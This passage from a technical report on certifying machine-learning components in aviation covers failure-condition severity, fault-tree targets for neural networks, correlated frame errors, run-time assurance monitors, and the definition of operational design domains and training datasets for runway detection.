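| The system gives misleading information and nobody notices | Major, or hazardous if traffic poses a threat | Catastrophic |

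For the advisory version, severity depends largely on whether the system reports its own fault. A pilot who knows the system is off will search the sky by eye, but one who doesn't know may assume the sky is clear because the display shows nothing. Cima and colleagues assume that crews stay as alert with the system as without it. This may be wrong, because people tend to look less carefully for things a machine usually finds for them. If crews do become less alert, the severity ratings for the advisory version are too low.

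The assessment also covers less obvious problems. The system should suppress alerts below 300 feet, where vehicles and parked aircraft would trigger them. If it fails to, the crew gets false alerts during take-off or landing, which Cima and colleagues rate as major.

The same network can need very different levels of assurance depending on its role. The Institute of Flight System Dynamics at the Technical University of Munich assigned DAL D to a runway-sign reader that only announces signs to the pilot. A version that also stops the aircraft at "do not enter" signs, unless the pilot overrides it, needs DAL C. For an autonomous aircraft, the same network would need DAL A or B.

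EASA does not initially accept learned components at those two levels, and the rules it proposed in 2025 also limit their criticality at first, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A hazardous rating usually leads to DAL B, yet Daedalean sought approval for PilotEye at DAL C. Daedalean removed the fault tree and the assignment of assurance levels from the public version of its report with EASA, so outsiders cannot check how it dealt with this difference. It may have sought DAL C because guidance for the smallest aeroplanes accepts a lower level for the same severity. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues assessed the safety of another system, which uses AI to line an aircraft up with the runway, at several levels to look for failure conditions that arise from the nature of AI.

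### From the hazard to a target for the model

In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers divide the permitted probability among the parts of a proposed architecture. They usually draw a fault tree with the hazard at the top. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event alone, and their probabilities roughly add up if they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

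Suppose that a camera system may dangerously miss traffic at most 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, the usual limit for a major failure condition. The aircraft has 10⁻² encounters per hour in which it needs the system, or one every hundred hours. A dangerous miss requires both an encounter and a failure to warn, so the permitted share of missed encounters is:

10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻³

The system may therefore miss at most one encounter in a thousand, a failure probability of 10⁻³. In the fault tree, an OR gate connects the failure to warn to its possible causes, such as an undetected camera failure, a warning lost by the display, or an aircraft the network did not find. If hardware faults account for 10⁻⁴, then 9 × 10⁻⁴ remains for the network.

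This target is correct only if the two figures behind it are correct. If traffic is ten times denser than the engineers assumed, the system must miss no more than one encounter in 10,000. If the authority rates a missed aircraft on a collision course as hazardous, the limit for large aeroplanes is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the system must miss no more than one in 100,000.

The surrounding system can reduce the reliability required of a model. In an illustrative assessment of vision-based landing, Durand and colleagues allow the network to miss the runway in one approach out of 10,000, while an erroneous pitch angle may occur only once in a billion. The network is allowed a higher error rate because it does not move the controls, and conventional subsystems check and limit its output.

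### Whether a model error can have a probability

Conventional fault trees assign probabilities to hardware failures but not to software errors, and a frozen network's errors resemble software errors. If the network misses an aircraft in a particular image, it will miss that aircraft every time it receives the same image.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that such an error can still have a probability because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. Pai defines the probability of failure as:

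P(wrong) = Σ 1(*x*) · P(*x*)

Here *x* is a possible input and P(*x*) is how often it occurs. 1(*x*) is 1 if the model gives the wrong answer for that input and 0 if it gives the right one. The sum is the long-run share of inputs that the model gets wrong. The model always gets the same inputs wrong, so how often it fails depends on how often those inputs occur.

The main objection is that nobody knows P(*x*) exactly. Suppose a network always misses dark aircraft against forest and never misses anything else. Such encounters might make up 0.1% of all encounters over desert and 5% over a wooded region, so the same network would miss aircraft fifty times as often over the woods. Pai accepts that the reliability figure holds only while the mix of inputs stays stable, and that the applicant must describe this mix carefully when defining the ODD.

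If the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA requires the applicant to estimate the probability of each failure mode conservatively from measured performance, and to add a margin because the model may do worse on new data. Because these error figures are averages, the agency also asks applicants to look for parts of the operational design domain (ODD) where errors are more common. It acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

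Pai's definition seems sound for a frozen model in a well-described environment. But it gives a probability for one input at a time, and the usual fault-tree arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. For a camera system, the independence assumption is the main problem.

### Twenty images with one cause of error

A camera takes many images during an encounter, so the network has many chances to find the other aircraft. Suppose it misses the aircraft in 30% of images, which sounds hopeless, and processes twenty images before it is too late to warn the pilot. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all twenty is:

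0.3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹

This is almost 30 million times better than the target of 10⁻³. However, the twenty images show the same aircraft against much the same background in the same light. If a dark aircraft is flying in front of dark ground, the network may miss it in every image for the same reason. In the extreme case, the network finds the aircraft in every image from seven out of ten encounters and in no image from the other three. The network still misses 30% of images, but the system now misses 30% of encounters.

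Most systems will fall somewhere between these extremes. If a share *c* of encounters is hard, and the network misses a share *q*ₕ of images in hard encounters and *q*ₑ in easy ones, a rough model for *n* images is:

P(all missed) = *c* · *q*ₕⁿ + (1 − *c*) · *q*ₑⁿ

Suppose one encounter in a hundred is dark on dark. The network misses 95% of the images in those encounters and about 29% in the rest, so its average miss rate is still 30%. The other encounters add almost nothing to the system's failure probability, but the dark-on-dark ones add 0.01 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6 × 10⁻³. That 1% of encounters puts the total at more than three times the target. A faster camera would not help much, since most of the extra images would repeat the same view.

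Cima and colleagues distinguish two causes of error on a video frame. Sometimes a network fails on one particular image, and changing a single pixel might correct the result, so the network is probably right on the next frame. In other cases the scene itself is difficult or has few counterparts in the training data, and errors then occur on several frames in a row. Tracking software, which combines detections over time, handles isolated errors well, but its usual methods assume that errors on successive frames are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring errors separately for different parts of the ODD, so that a good average doesn't hide poor performance in one part.

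The same problem affects false alarms. Suppose the network reports a nonexistent aircraft in 1% of images. If one detection in twenty images triggers a warning, and errors are independent, about 18% of twenty-image periods will produce a false warning. Requiring three detections reduces this to about 0.1%, while the probability of missing a real aircraft rises only to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But counting detections does not remove an error that recurs in every frame. Cima and colleagues, for example, mention traffic cones that a network consistently detected as helicopters.

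### The aircraft emergency braking case

In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) assessed a camera system that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and can warn the crew or apply the brakes. Pai later revised the assessment to consider only the warning. Because the crew is already responsible for seeing the signs, a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

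The earlier assessment treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai separates the two because the network can fail to detect a sign, and so give no warning, while all the equipment is working. Pai's fault tree leaves out errors in conventional software, as ARP4761A recommends, but departs from normal practice by including the failure to confirm a sign as an event with its own probability. The learned component is allowed a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an average flight passes two such signs.

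The system has little time to act. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. The system must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. It processes twelve images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so seven misses are enough for failure. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the system misses the sign with probability:

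P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai requires *p* to be at most 0.1, and the result at 0.1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The earlier assessment allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required five detections. For those values, Pai's formula gives a missed-sign rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

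Pai admits that successive video images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that the applicant must then test the system against them with realistic sequences of images. This argument works for the limit on missed signs but not for the requirement on single images. Suppose fading makes one sign in ten undetectable to the network, which detects the others perfectly. The network meets the requirement of 0.1 per image but misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. The safety case must therefore rest on tests of whole approaches to many different signs. Pai's calculation also leaves out false detections, an omission that Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

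### Backups and second models

If the model cannot meet its target alone, another part of the system has to catch some of its errors. A conventional backup is attractive because engineers can assure it by familiar methods. For the traffic system, it might be a receiver that picks up other aircraft's radio transmissions. But the receiver cannot detect a glider that has no transmitter, and the pilot needs the cameras most for aircraft of that kind. Engineers can credit the receiver in the fault tree only for encounters where it can work.

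If a network replaces an existing calculation, as in Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function, the old calculation could serve as the backup. But the aircraft would then need a computer powerful enough to run it, which would remove much of the benefit of using a network.

A second model can also help, to an extent that depends on how often the two models fail together:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

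If models A and B each miss 1% of encounters and their errors are independent, both miss 10⁻⁴ of encounters, which meets the limit of 10⁻³. If model B misses half of the encounters that model A misses, both miss 5 × 10⁻³, five times the limit. Two networks with different structures may still make the same mistakes if developers train them on the same images. Adding an infrared camera with its own model would make the errors more independent, because a warm engine can stand out against the ground when dark paint does not, though cloud could block both cameras.

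EASA tells applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. It also bars them from lowering the assurance level of any item inside an ML constituent. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes replace one item at a higher level with two independent items at lower levels, but this rule prevents this for two networks in the same constituent.

Designers can also limit what the network does. Cima and colleagues use a network only to find objects in single images and use conventional software to track them. They contrast this with an "end-to-end" design, in which one network would take camera images and move the control surfaces directly. An error in that network would reach the controls without passing through any component that engineers can check by the usual methods.

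### Monitors with a simpler fallback

Another approach is to accept that the complex function may fail and limit what happens when it does. In ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft, a safety monitor watches the complex function, and a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function if the aircraft approaches an unsafe condition. Developers assure the monitor, switch and recovery function to a high level, and the complex function to a lower one.

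Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why developers would use this design with neural networks. They cannot rule out unexpected behavior by the network, but they can build a system in which that behavior does not affect safety.

Collins built a demonstration system in which a neural network finds the centreline for a taxiing aircraft to follow. Cima and colleagues describe the system's monitors, which can stop the aircraft. One uses satellite and inertial navigation to detect when the aircraft strays too far to the side. Another finds the centreline with conventional image processing and compares the result with the network's. A third checks whether the image differs from the training data, but Collins did not trust this one enough to make safety depend on it. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled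 Systems* that the system could remain safe despite defects in the network.

Taxiing suits this approach because navigation equipment can measure the aircraft's position without the network, and stopping is usually safe. Cima and colleagues doubt that the approach works as well elsewhere. Stopping is dangerous on an active runway, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop at all. A monitor for traffic detection would have to find aircraft that the network had missed, which is as hard as the original task. Switching between controllers may also introduce unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures and does not make the network work correctly.

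They conclude that a network, its tracking software and its check for unfamiliar inputs should together have a high assurance level, and that adding an F3269 monitor should not lower it. They also report that EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. Their criticism is convincing for perception, where the monitor needs to know what is outside the aircraft, but weaker where trusted sensors can directly measure the unsafe condition, such as flying too low or leaving a permitted area.

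The hazard assessment also has to cover a monitor's false alarms, because stopping an aircraft unnecessarily may block a taxiway or force another aircraft to abandon its landing. Suppose a taxiing network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 99% of these errors but also stops the aircraft without cause in 1% of runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor will make about one necessary stop and ten unnecessary ones.

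### Trials of monitored systems

The most demanding flight trial of such a design supervised a human pilot and not a learned function. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested their software on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if it took over immediately and flew a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It calculates the remaining safety margin as:

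*h*_I(*x*) = min { *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), min *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) }, with the inner minimum taken over 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T*

Here *x* is the aircraft's present state and φ(θ, *x*) is its predicted state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre. The function *h* gives the distance from the limit, such as the height above a minimum altitude. The function *h*_b is zero or positive if the aircraft ends the manoeuvre, after *T* seconds, in a state that the backup controller can keep safe from then on. For example, if the aircraft is diving and is predicted to level out 200 feet above the minimum, the backup manoeuvre can still keep it above the limit. As this margin shrinks, the software gradually blends the backup manoeuvre's commands with the pilot's, and it can override the pilot completely if necessary. This is less abrupt than the switch in many monitored designs.

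In fourteen scenarios over five flights, the software enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position. Pilots sometimes deliberately tried to break these limits, but the aircraft stayed within them every time. Singletary and colleagues intend the same software to supervise AI controllers. The method can be used whoever or whatever issues the commands, but it requires an accurate model of the aircraft's motion and correct measurements of its state. Fourteen scenarios are also too few to establish a failure rate as low as certification requires.

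Other work is less complete or concerns different systems. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones in which safety functions ran independently of an autopilot that the team did not rely on. They assessed risk during flight and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft back into formation while a monitor enforced a boundary and prevented collisions. The plan includes a safety pilot and separate tests of the monitor with a scripted controller, which would let the team trigger the monitor without waiting for the network to make a mistake.

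Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) apply safety arguments to a monitored neural-network controller under US military airworthiness criteria in *Bridging the Gap*. They consider these criteria difficult or impossible for such a controller to meet on its own. Few figures have been published on how often monitors of learned functions miss a dangerous error or intervene without cause, so an applicant cannot take these rates from an earlier project and will have to measure them.

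### Recognising inputs outside the operating conditions

Test results for a model apply only to inputs like those in the tests. EASA therefore expects applicants to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain and keep the aircraft safe when they occur. A simple range check may be enough for altitude or speed, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, and nobody can list all the acceptable combinations.

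Cima and colleagues suggest measuring the brightness, contrast and texture of each image, or each part of it, and comparing the results with the expected range. Designers can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data. These methods reduce each image to a much smaller set of numbers, so some unusual images will produce ordinary values. For instance, brightening a very dark image may let it pass a brightness check without restoring detail the camera failed to record.

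Developers cannot rely on the network's own confidence score alone to detect unfamiliar inputs. A well-calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when its score is 70%, but good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee meaningful scores on unfamiliar ones. Cima and colleagues warn that the scores of modern networks are often poorly calibrated, so developers must check them and may need to correct them.

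These checks are most useful when they turn an unreported failure into a reported one. For the advisory traffic system, an unreported failure is hazardous if traffic poses a threat, but a reported failure is only minor. If the display shades the part of the view where contrast is too low, the pilot knows to search there by eye.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor protects the aircraft only if it works when the model fails:

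P(dangerous miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor gives no warning, given that the model misses)

The traffic system in the earlier example misses 3.6 × 10⁻³ of encounters, nearly all of them involving dark aircraft against dark ground. Suppose its designers add a second network, trained on the same images, to check the first. It catches 95% of the errors that testers insert at random, but only 10% of the dark-on-dark misses. Adding it therefore lowers the miss rate only to about 3.2 × 10⁻³. A check for unfamiliar images may not help either, because dark forest can be an ordinary background in the training data.

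A monitor that measures local contrast would do better. If it flagged 90% of the encounters in which the network misses a dark aircraft, unreported misses would fall to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which meets the target. But it cannot detect whether an aircraft is present, so it has to flag every dark patch of ground, even when no aircraft is there. Over forest at dusk it might flag most of the view for much of the flight, and pilots would soon learn to ignore its warnings. The applicant has to set a threshold that keeps both misses and false alarms acceptable, and report both rates.

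A monitor's performance during model failures is hard to measure because a good model rarely fails. A model that misses one encounter in a thousand will produce only about ten misses in 10,000 test encounters, which is too few to judge the monitor. Testers can collect more misses by deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as flying dark aircraft over forest, but only for causes of error they have already thought of.

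## Defining the operating conditions and assembling the data

A reliability target for a model is meaningful only under stated conditions, which also determine what data engineers should collect. Engineers define these conditions in three steps. The concept of operations describes in ordinary language who will use the system, for what purpose and in which situations. The operational domain (OD) lists the conditions in which the whole system must work. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which the ML component must work, in enough detail to guide the choice of training data.

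### From the concept of operations to the ODD

Aircraft makers have long recorded the conditions in which a product must work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers these records too informal for systems that use AI and not detailed enough for selecting data, so it asks for both an operational domain (OD) and an operational design domain (ODD). Carmakers, who coined the term ODD, use it for the whole driving system.

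The extra detail matters because a learned function gets its behaviour from data, as *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) points out. A gap in an ODD may leave a test undone, as a gap in a conventional list of operating conditions may, but it may also deprive the network of examples it needed to learn from.

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a landing system that must work from −5 to 40 °C, in mist or sunshine. The network receives only pixels, so engineers have to work out how mist changes an image's contrast and brightness, and write the resulting ranges into the operational design domain (ODD).

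EASA's objectives leave the method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table adapted from a standard for automated cars. Each row names an attribute of the scenery, the environment or the moving objects, lists its values, and marks them as included or excluded. For the ODD, two more columns give the expected distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them.

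A developer who includes a value commits the system to working with that value in every combination with the other included values. If the table includes both rain and night, it covers rainy nights, whether or not anyone has images of them. Leaving out an attribute amounts to assuming that it has no effect, which somebody has to check.

Developers derive the ODD from the OD's attributes, so it starts as a subset of the OD, but it can end up larger. Werner and colleagues note that a network may perform better if its ODD extends somewhat beyond the conditions in which the aircraft will use the network.

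### An ODD for runway detection

Cappi and colleagues examine vision-based landing, in which the system calculates the aircraft's position from a camera's view of the runway. A neural network draws a box around the runway, another stage locates the runway's four corners, and the system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the position from those corners. Their operational design domain (ODD) is defined for the network that draws the box.

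The definition of the operating conditions starts with six numbers, three for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for its attitude. Their permitted ranges form the approach cone. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defined this cone for an open collection of landing images, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) later revised the cone.

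| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m before the runway threshold |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°, or ±18.5° in the last 2,500 m |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, ±15° down to 2,500 m, then ±10° |

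Most of the new cone's ranges are wider than the old cone's, although Bougacha and colleagues describe the new cone as tighter. Images that filled the old cone would therefore leave parts of the new one empty. The roll limit now depends on distance, because an aircraft may still be turning towards the runway 6 kilometres out, but a 30° bank just before touchdown would be dangerous.

Cappi and colleagues then exclude conditions one at a time. The runway must have the stripes at its threshold that pilots call a piano. The aircraft must be in the approach cone of only one runway, because the network cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use. The whole runway must be visible. Finally, they allow only clear daylight, because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

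Each condition excluded from the ODD makes the network's task easier but restricts the aircraft. If the ODD excludes cloud, either the OD must exclude it too or another part of the system must take over, so Cappi and colleagues send such restrictions back to be negotiated at the system level. The restrictions can be severe. The original LARD images came only from airports with a single runway, but according to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

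Two conditions that look reasonable separately can also contradict each other. The original LARD measures distance from the aiming point, which is 300 metres past the threshold. At the near limit of 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, the aircraft has already crossed the threshold, and a forward-facing camera cannot see the two nearest corners of the runway. This position is within the table's limits but violates the condition that the whole runway must be visible. LARD 2.0 removes the conflict by setting the near limit 280 metres before the threshold.

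Engineers next translate the ranges into properties of the image. For a runway of width *W* at distance *D*, the width in the image is roughly:

width in pixels ≈ *f* · *W* / *D*, where *f* = (image width ÷ 2) ÷ tan(field of view ÷ 2)

For an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, as in a typical LARD 2.0 scenario, the focal length *f* is about 887 pixels. The near end of a 45-metre-wide runway is then about 140 pixels wide from 280 metres away, but only 7 pixels wide from 6,000 metres. At 6,000 metres, a 1.8-metre-wide stripe in the piano, the striped marking at the runway threshold, is only about a quarter of a pixel wide, so the network cannot rely on the marking.

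Cappi and colleagues also sort visual features by how much they should matter. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower may help, but the network must work without one. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. Cars are a sign that the object is a motorway. These judgements lead to data requirements. For example, if the colour of the grass must not matter, the images need to show runways surrounded by green, brown and white.

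### Choosing among ten million combinations

The approach cone has six parameters. Time of day, visibility, runway surface and type of terrain bring the total to ten. If engineers divide each parameter into five bands, the number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, they would cover only 1.1% of all combinations. Covering each combination ten times would require almost 98 million images. Some combinations cannot occur, and others, such as steep banks close to the runway, fall outside the ODD. For the rest, the applicant has to choose a coverage rule and justify it.

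One option is to include every pair of values at least once. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, giving 1,125 combinations. A single image covers 45 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 25 images. But this rule can miss problems that require three conditions together, such as glare from a wet runway when the aircraft is flying towards a low sun. Every set of three values would require 15,000 combinations, with a minimum of 125 images. A real dataset needs many images of each combination, from many runways, but these minimums are low enough to make covering every pair or triple feasible, even though covering every combination of all ten parameters is not.

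The applicant also needs images near the limits of the ODD, especially where several parameters approach their limits at once. Random sampling seldom produces these. If the six geometric parameters vary uniformly and independently, all six will fall in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges in about 6 of every 100,000 images (0.2⁶). However, the six parameters have only 64 combinations of minimum and maximum values, so engineers can generate images for each one.

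Training images from just outside the limits can also help. Bougacha and colleagues trained one network only on runways inside the ODD and another on those plus runways up to twice the limits. The network with the wider training found 95% of the 8,178 test runways in this outer band, compared with 57% for the other. But inside the ODD, the wider training lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, largely because the scoring treated detections in the outer band as false alarms. Whether they are false alarms depends on the system, because a pilot may want to see a runway before lining up with it, while an autopilot should not steer towards a runway in the outer band.

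### Qualities the data must have

The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 requires applicants to turn the ODD into data quality requirements. Cappi and colleagues concentrate on four.

| Requirement | Meaning | Question about runway images |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source can supply data fit for the purpose | Do generated images resemble those from the aircraft's camera? |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD according to stated criteria | Do images come from every part of the approach cone? |
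| Representativeness | The data cover each parameter's full range in the specified proportions | Do distances, angles and lighting occur as often as the ODD specifies? |
| Accuracy | Values and labels are close to the truth and unambiguous | Do the marked corners match the real ones? |

The draft also calls for traceability in both directions, from each part of the ODD to data that cover it and from each image back to a part of the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 LARD training images and found only 7,868 of them, or 64%, inside the original approach cone. Cappi and colleagues had reported that the training images span the whole cone. Both findings can be true, because the images can cover the whole cone even if some lie outside it.

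Some images may fall outside the cone because Ducoffe and colleagues generated positions by adding normally distributed noise to the middle of each range, and a normal distribution has no hard limits. If 93% of values fall inside each range independently, only 0.93⁶, or 65%, of images fall inside all six. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone before training. They could not check the weather or lighting because LARD's records do not include them.

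Aviation already has a standard for careful data handling, RTCA's DO-200B, which covers the processing of aeronautical data such as navigation databases. Suppliers and users agree on requirements for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and traceability, and each organisation in the chain shows that its processing preserves them. A machine-learning team can work the same way by recording the origin of every image, freezing each version of the dataset and logging every change to a label.

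Werner and colleagues list DO-200B among the standards that are insufficient for AI-based systems. One limitation for training data is that no reference gives the correct mix of runway images, whereas a waypoint can be checked against its correct coordinates.

### Simulated images and automatic labels

Labelled photographs of landings are scarce. The original LARD dataset has 14,433 training images, all from Google Earth Studio, a program that renders views from satellite imagery. Its test set has about 2,200 more rendered images and only 103 real ones, which Ducoffe and colleagues took from landing videos and labelled by hand.

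Generated images take little work to label, because someone marks a runway's four corners once, in geographic coordinates, and a program projects them onto every image of that runway. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google's undisclosed processing of the satellite imagery may introduce biases. Cappi and colleagues leave the comparison of generated and real images to future work, so they have not yet shown that the source is suitable.

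LARD 2.0 covers 260 airports, using images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The same coordinates can fall in slightly different places in each source, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label unusable. Bougacha and colleagues therefore viewed each runway end from directly above in every source. They trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the corners, then calculated corrected coordinates. The labels for one network therefore depend partly on another network, and any error the detector made on a runway would recur in every image of that runway.

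Cleaning the data can also change the mix of conditions. The plan called for nearly 150,000 images, but about a quarter failed quality control. Some were taken from positions inside hillsides, and others showed runways with missing markings or distorted terrain. Those images were useless, but discarding them probably left fewer examples from mountainous airports. The applicant should repeat the coverage count after cleaning.

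Bougacha and colleagues found that a network trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the remaining four programs. Training on images from all five gave the best average result. This supports using several sources, but the test images came from the same five programs, so the results do not show how the network would perform with a real camera.

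Automatic labels can also hide the fact that a network is guessing. The labelling program calculates the runway's corners from geometry, so it marks them correctly even when engineers add fog thick enough to turn the image blank grey. The network may then learn to guess the runway's usual position near the middle of the image, and the test will count the guess as correct. A similar problem arises when people label images by correcting an earlier model's output, because they tend to accept plausible answers. One warning sign is a network that reports runways where people see only fog. Having people label a sample of images from scratch would expose the problem.

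### Keeping the sets independent

Leakage occurs when information passes between the training set, the validation set (used for tuning) and the test set, so that the network's test score partly reflects memorisation. Splitting video frames at random almost guarantees leakage, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Dario and colleagues split LARD by runway rather than at random because images of the same runway are too similar. They put 22 runways in the training set and 5 others in the validation set. The sets may still not be fully separate, because a strip of tarmac usually counts as two runways, one for each landing direction, and LARD's 32 training runways are at 16 airports with one strip each. One end of a strip could therefore be in the training set and the other in the validation set, with the same hangars and fields in view.

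Bougacha and colleagues take the safer approach of assigning whole airports to one set or the other, about half to each. A sharp fall in performance at an airport in none of the sets may be a sign of leakage in the earlier results.

### What MLEAP found about measuring data quality

EASA commissioned a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find practical ways to meet its objectives. The final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. The researchers tried methods on small datasets, then larger ones, and finally aviation tasks. The methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but the experiments on speech produced nothing helpful.

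They found almost no tools designed to measure either quality, so developers have to adapt general measures. No method was sufficient alone, and none could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. Experts had to interpret every result carefully.

Entropy, one of these general measures, shows the difficulty. It describes how evenly data are spread across bands:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of images in band *k*. With five visibility bands, entropy is highest, at 2.32 bits, when each band holds 20% of the images. But if 96% of real approaches are in clear air and 1% fall in each of the other bands, a representative set scores 0.32 bits. A set with a high score therefore covers poor visibility well but does not match the mix of conditions in real traffic.

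Galibert and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable because a network needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them. They want the ODD to state the intended balance. Developers can then over-represent fog in the data and weight the test results by how often fog occurs in service. But they need to know that frequency, and measuring either quality objectively requires knowing exactly which conditions can occur and how often.

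Comparing one part of a dataset with another does not show how well the data represent real operating conditions. Cappi and colleagues assume that LARD's test set represents the operational design domain (ODD) and show that the training set has similar distributions. Most of the images in both sets came from the same generator, so the similarity is weak evidence about real approaches. Their check was still useful for finding conditions that are rare in the data. For example, few images show the runway large in the frame, as it appears shortly before touchdown, when there is the least time to recover from an error.

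MLEAP recommends using the ODD to specify the data before collection and using the trained model's errors to find gaps afterwards. For now, applicants can use measurements to support a claim that the data are complete, but the claim still depends on expert judgement.

### Writing the ODD from experts or from data

Experts can write an operational design domain (ODD) before any data exist and can include dangerous conditions that aircraft rarely meet. They usually know the range of each parameter but find it harder to describe how parameters interact, such as how weather and visibility affect landing speed. A table that lists each range separately may therefore include combinations that never occur.

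Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each record *i* gives nearby conditions a score αᵢ between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance from the record increases. The method combines the scores of all *N* records:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) · (1 − α₂(*x*)) · … · (1 − α_N(*x*))

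If a condition scores 0.5 from one record, 0.4 from another and zero from the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold, which developers set using separate records and a limit on how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method reduces the influence of nearby records until the score is low enough. The same data always produce the same ODD, and its boundary can follow curved relationships that a table of ranges cannot express.

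Christensen and colleagues tested a method for deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data on artificial problems and an aviation case. The method runs automatically only after people have chosen its parameters and identified the conditions that lie outside the ODD. Data from a season without snow would produce an ODD that excludes snow, and a faulty sensor reading could cause the ODD to include an impossible condition. Records of where aircraft flew also do not show that a neural network works there.

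The most serious objection to deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from a dataset is that the same dataset will nearly always appear to cover it, even if the ODD is incomplete. Developers need an independent description of the intended operation, which the concept of operations provides. The data-driven method therefore seems more useful for checking an ODD that experts have written. If the experts include conditions that the data lack, the team must collect more data or narrow the ODD. If aircraft often meet conditions that the experts excluded, the concept of operations may be wrong.

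Neither approach will find a condition that nobody listed or recorded. For example, Cappi and colleagues noticed that people may use dark tyre marks to recognise a runway, perhaps without realising it. A newly resurfaced runway has no such marks. If every runway in the data has them, a network could learn to depend on them, and every check against the listed parameters would still pass. Such a gap shows up as a cluster of errors in images that look ordinary on every listed parameter. Engineers then have to work out what those images have in common, add it to the ODD and collect examples with and without it.

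## Training the model and testing it statistically

Once the data is ready, the team trains a model and must then show how well it will perform on inputs it has never seen. EASA's concept paper sets fifteen objectives for the work between choosing a type of model and freezing the finished one. These objectives require records as well as results, because an auditor usually arrives after training is over. The table follows the objectives and adds some records that Durand and colleagues kept for their runway detector.

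| Stage | What the team does | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the model type, loss function and training method, and sets acceptable levels of error, stability and robustness | Requirements that predate the training, with reasons |
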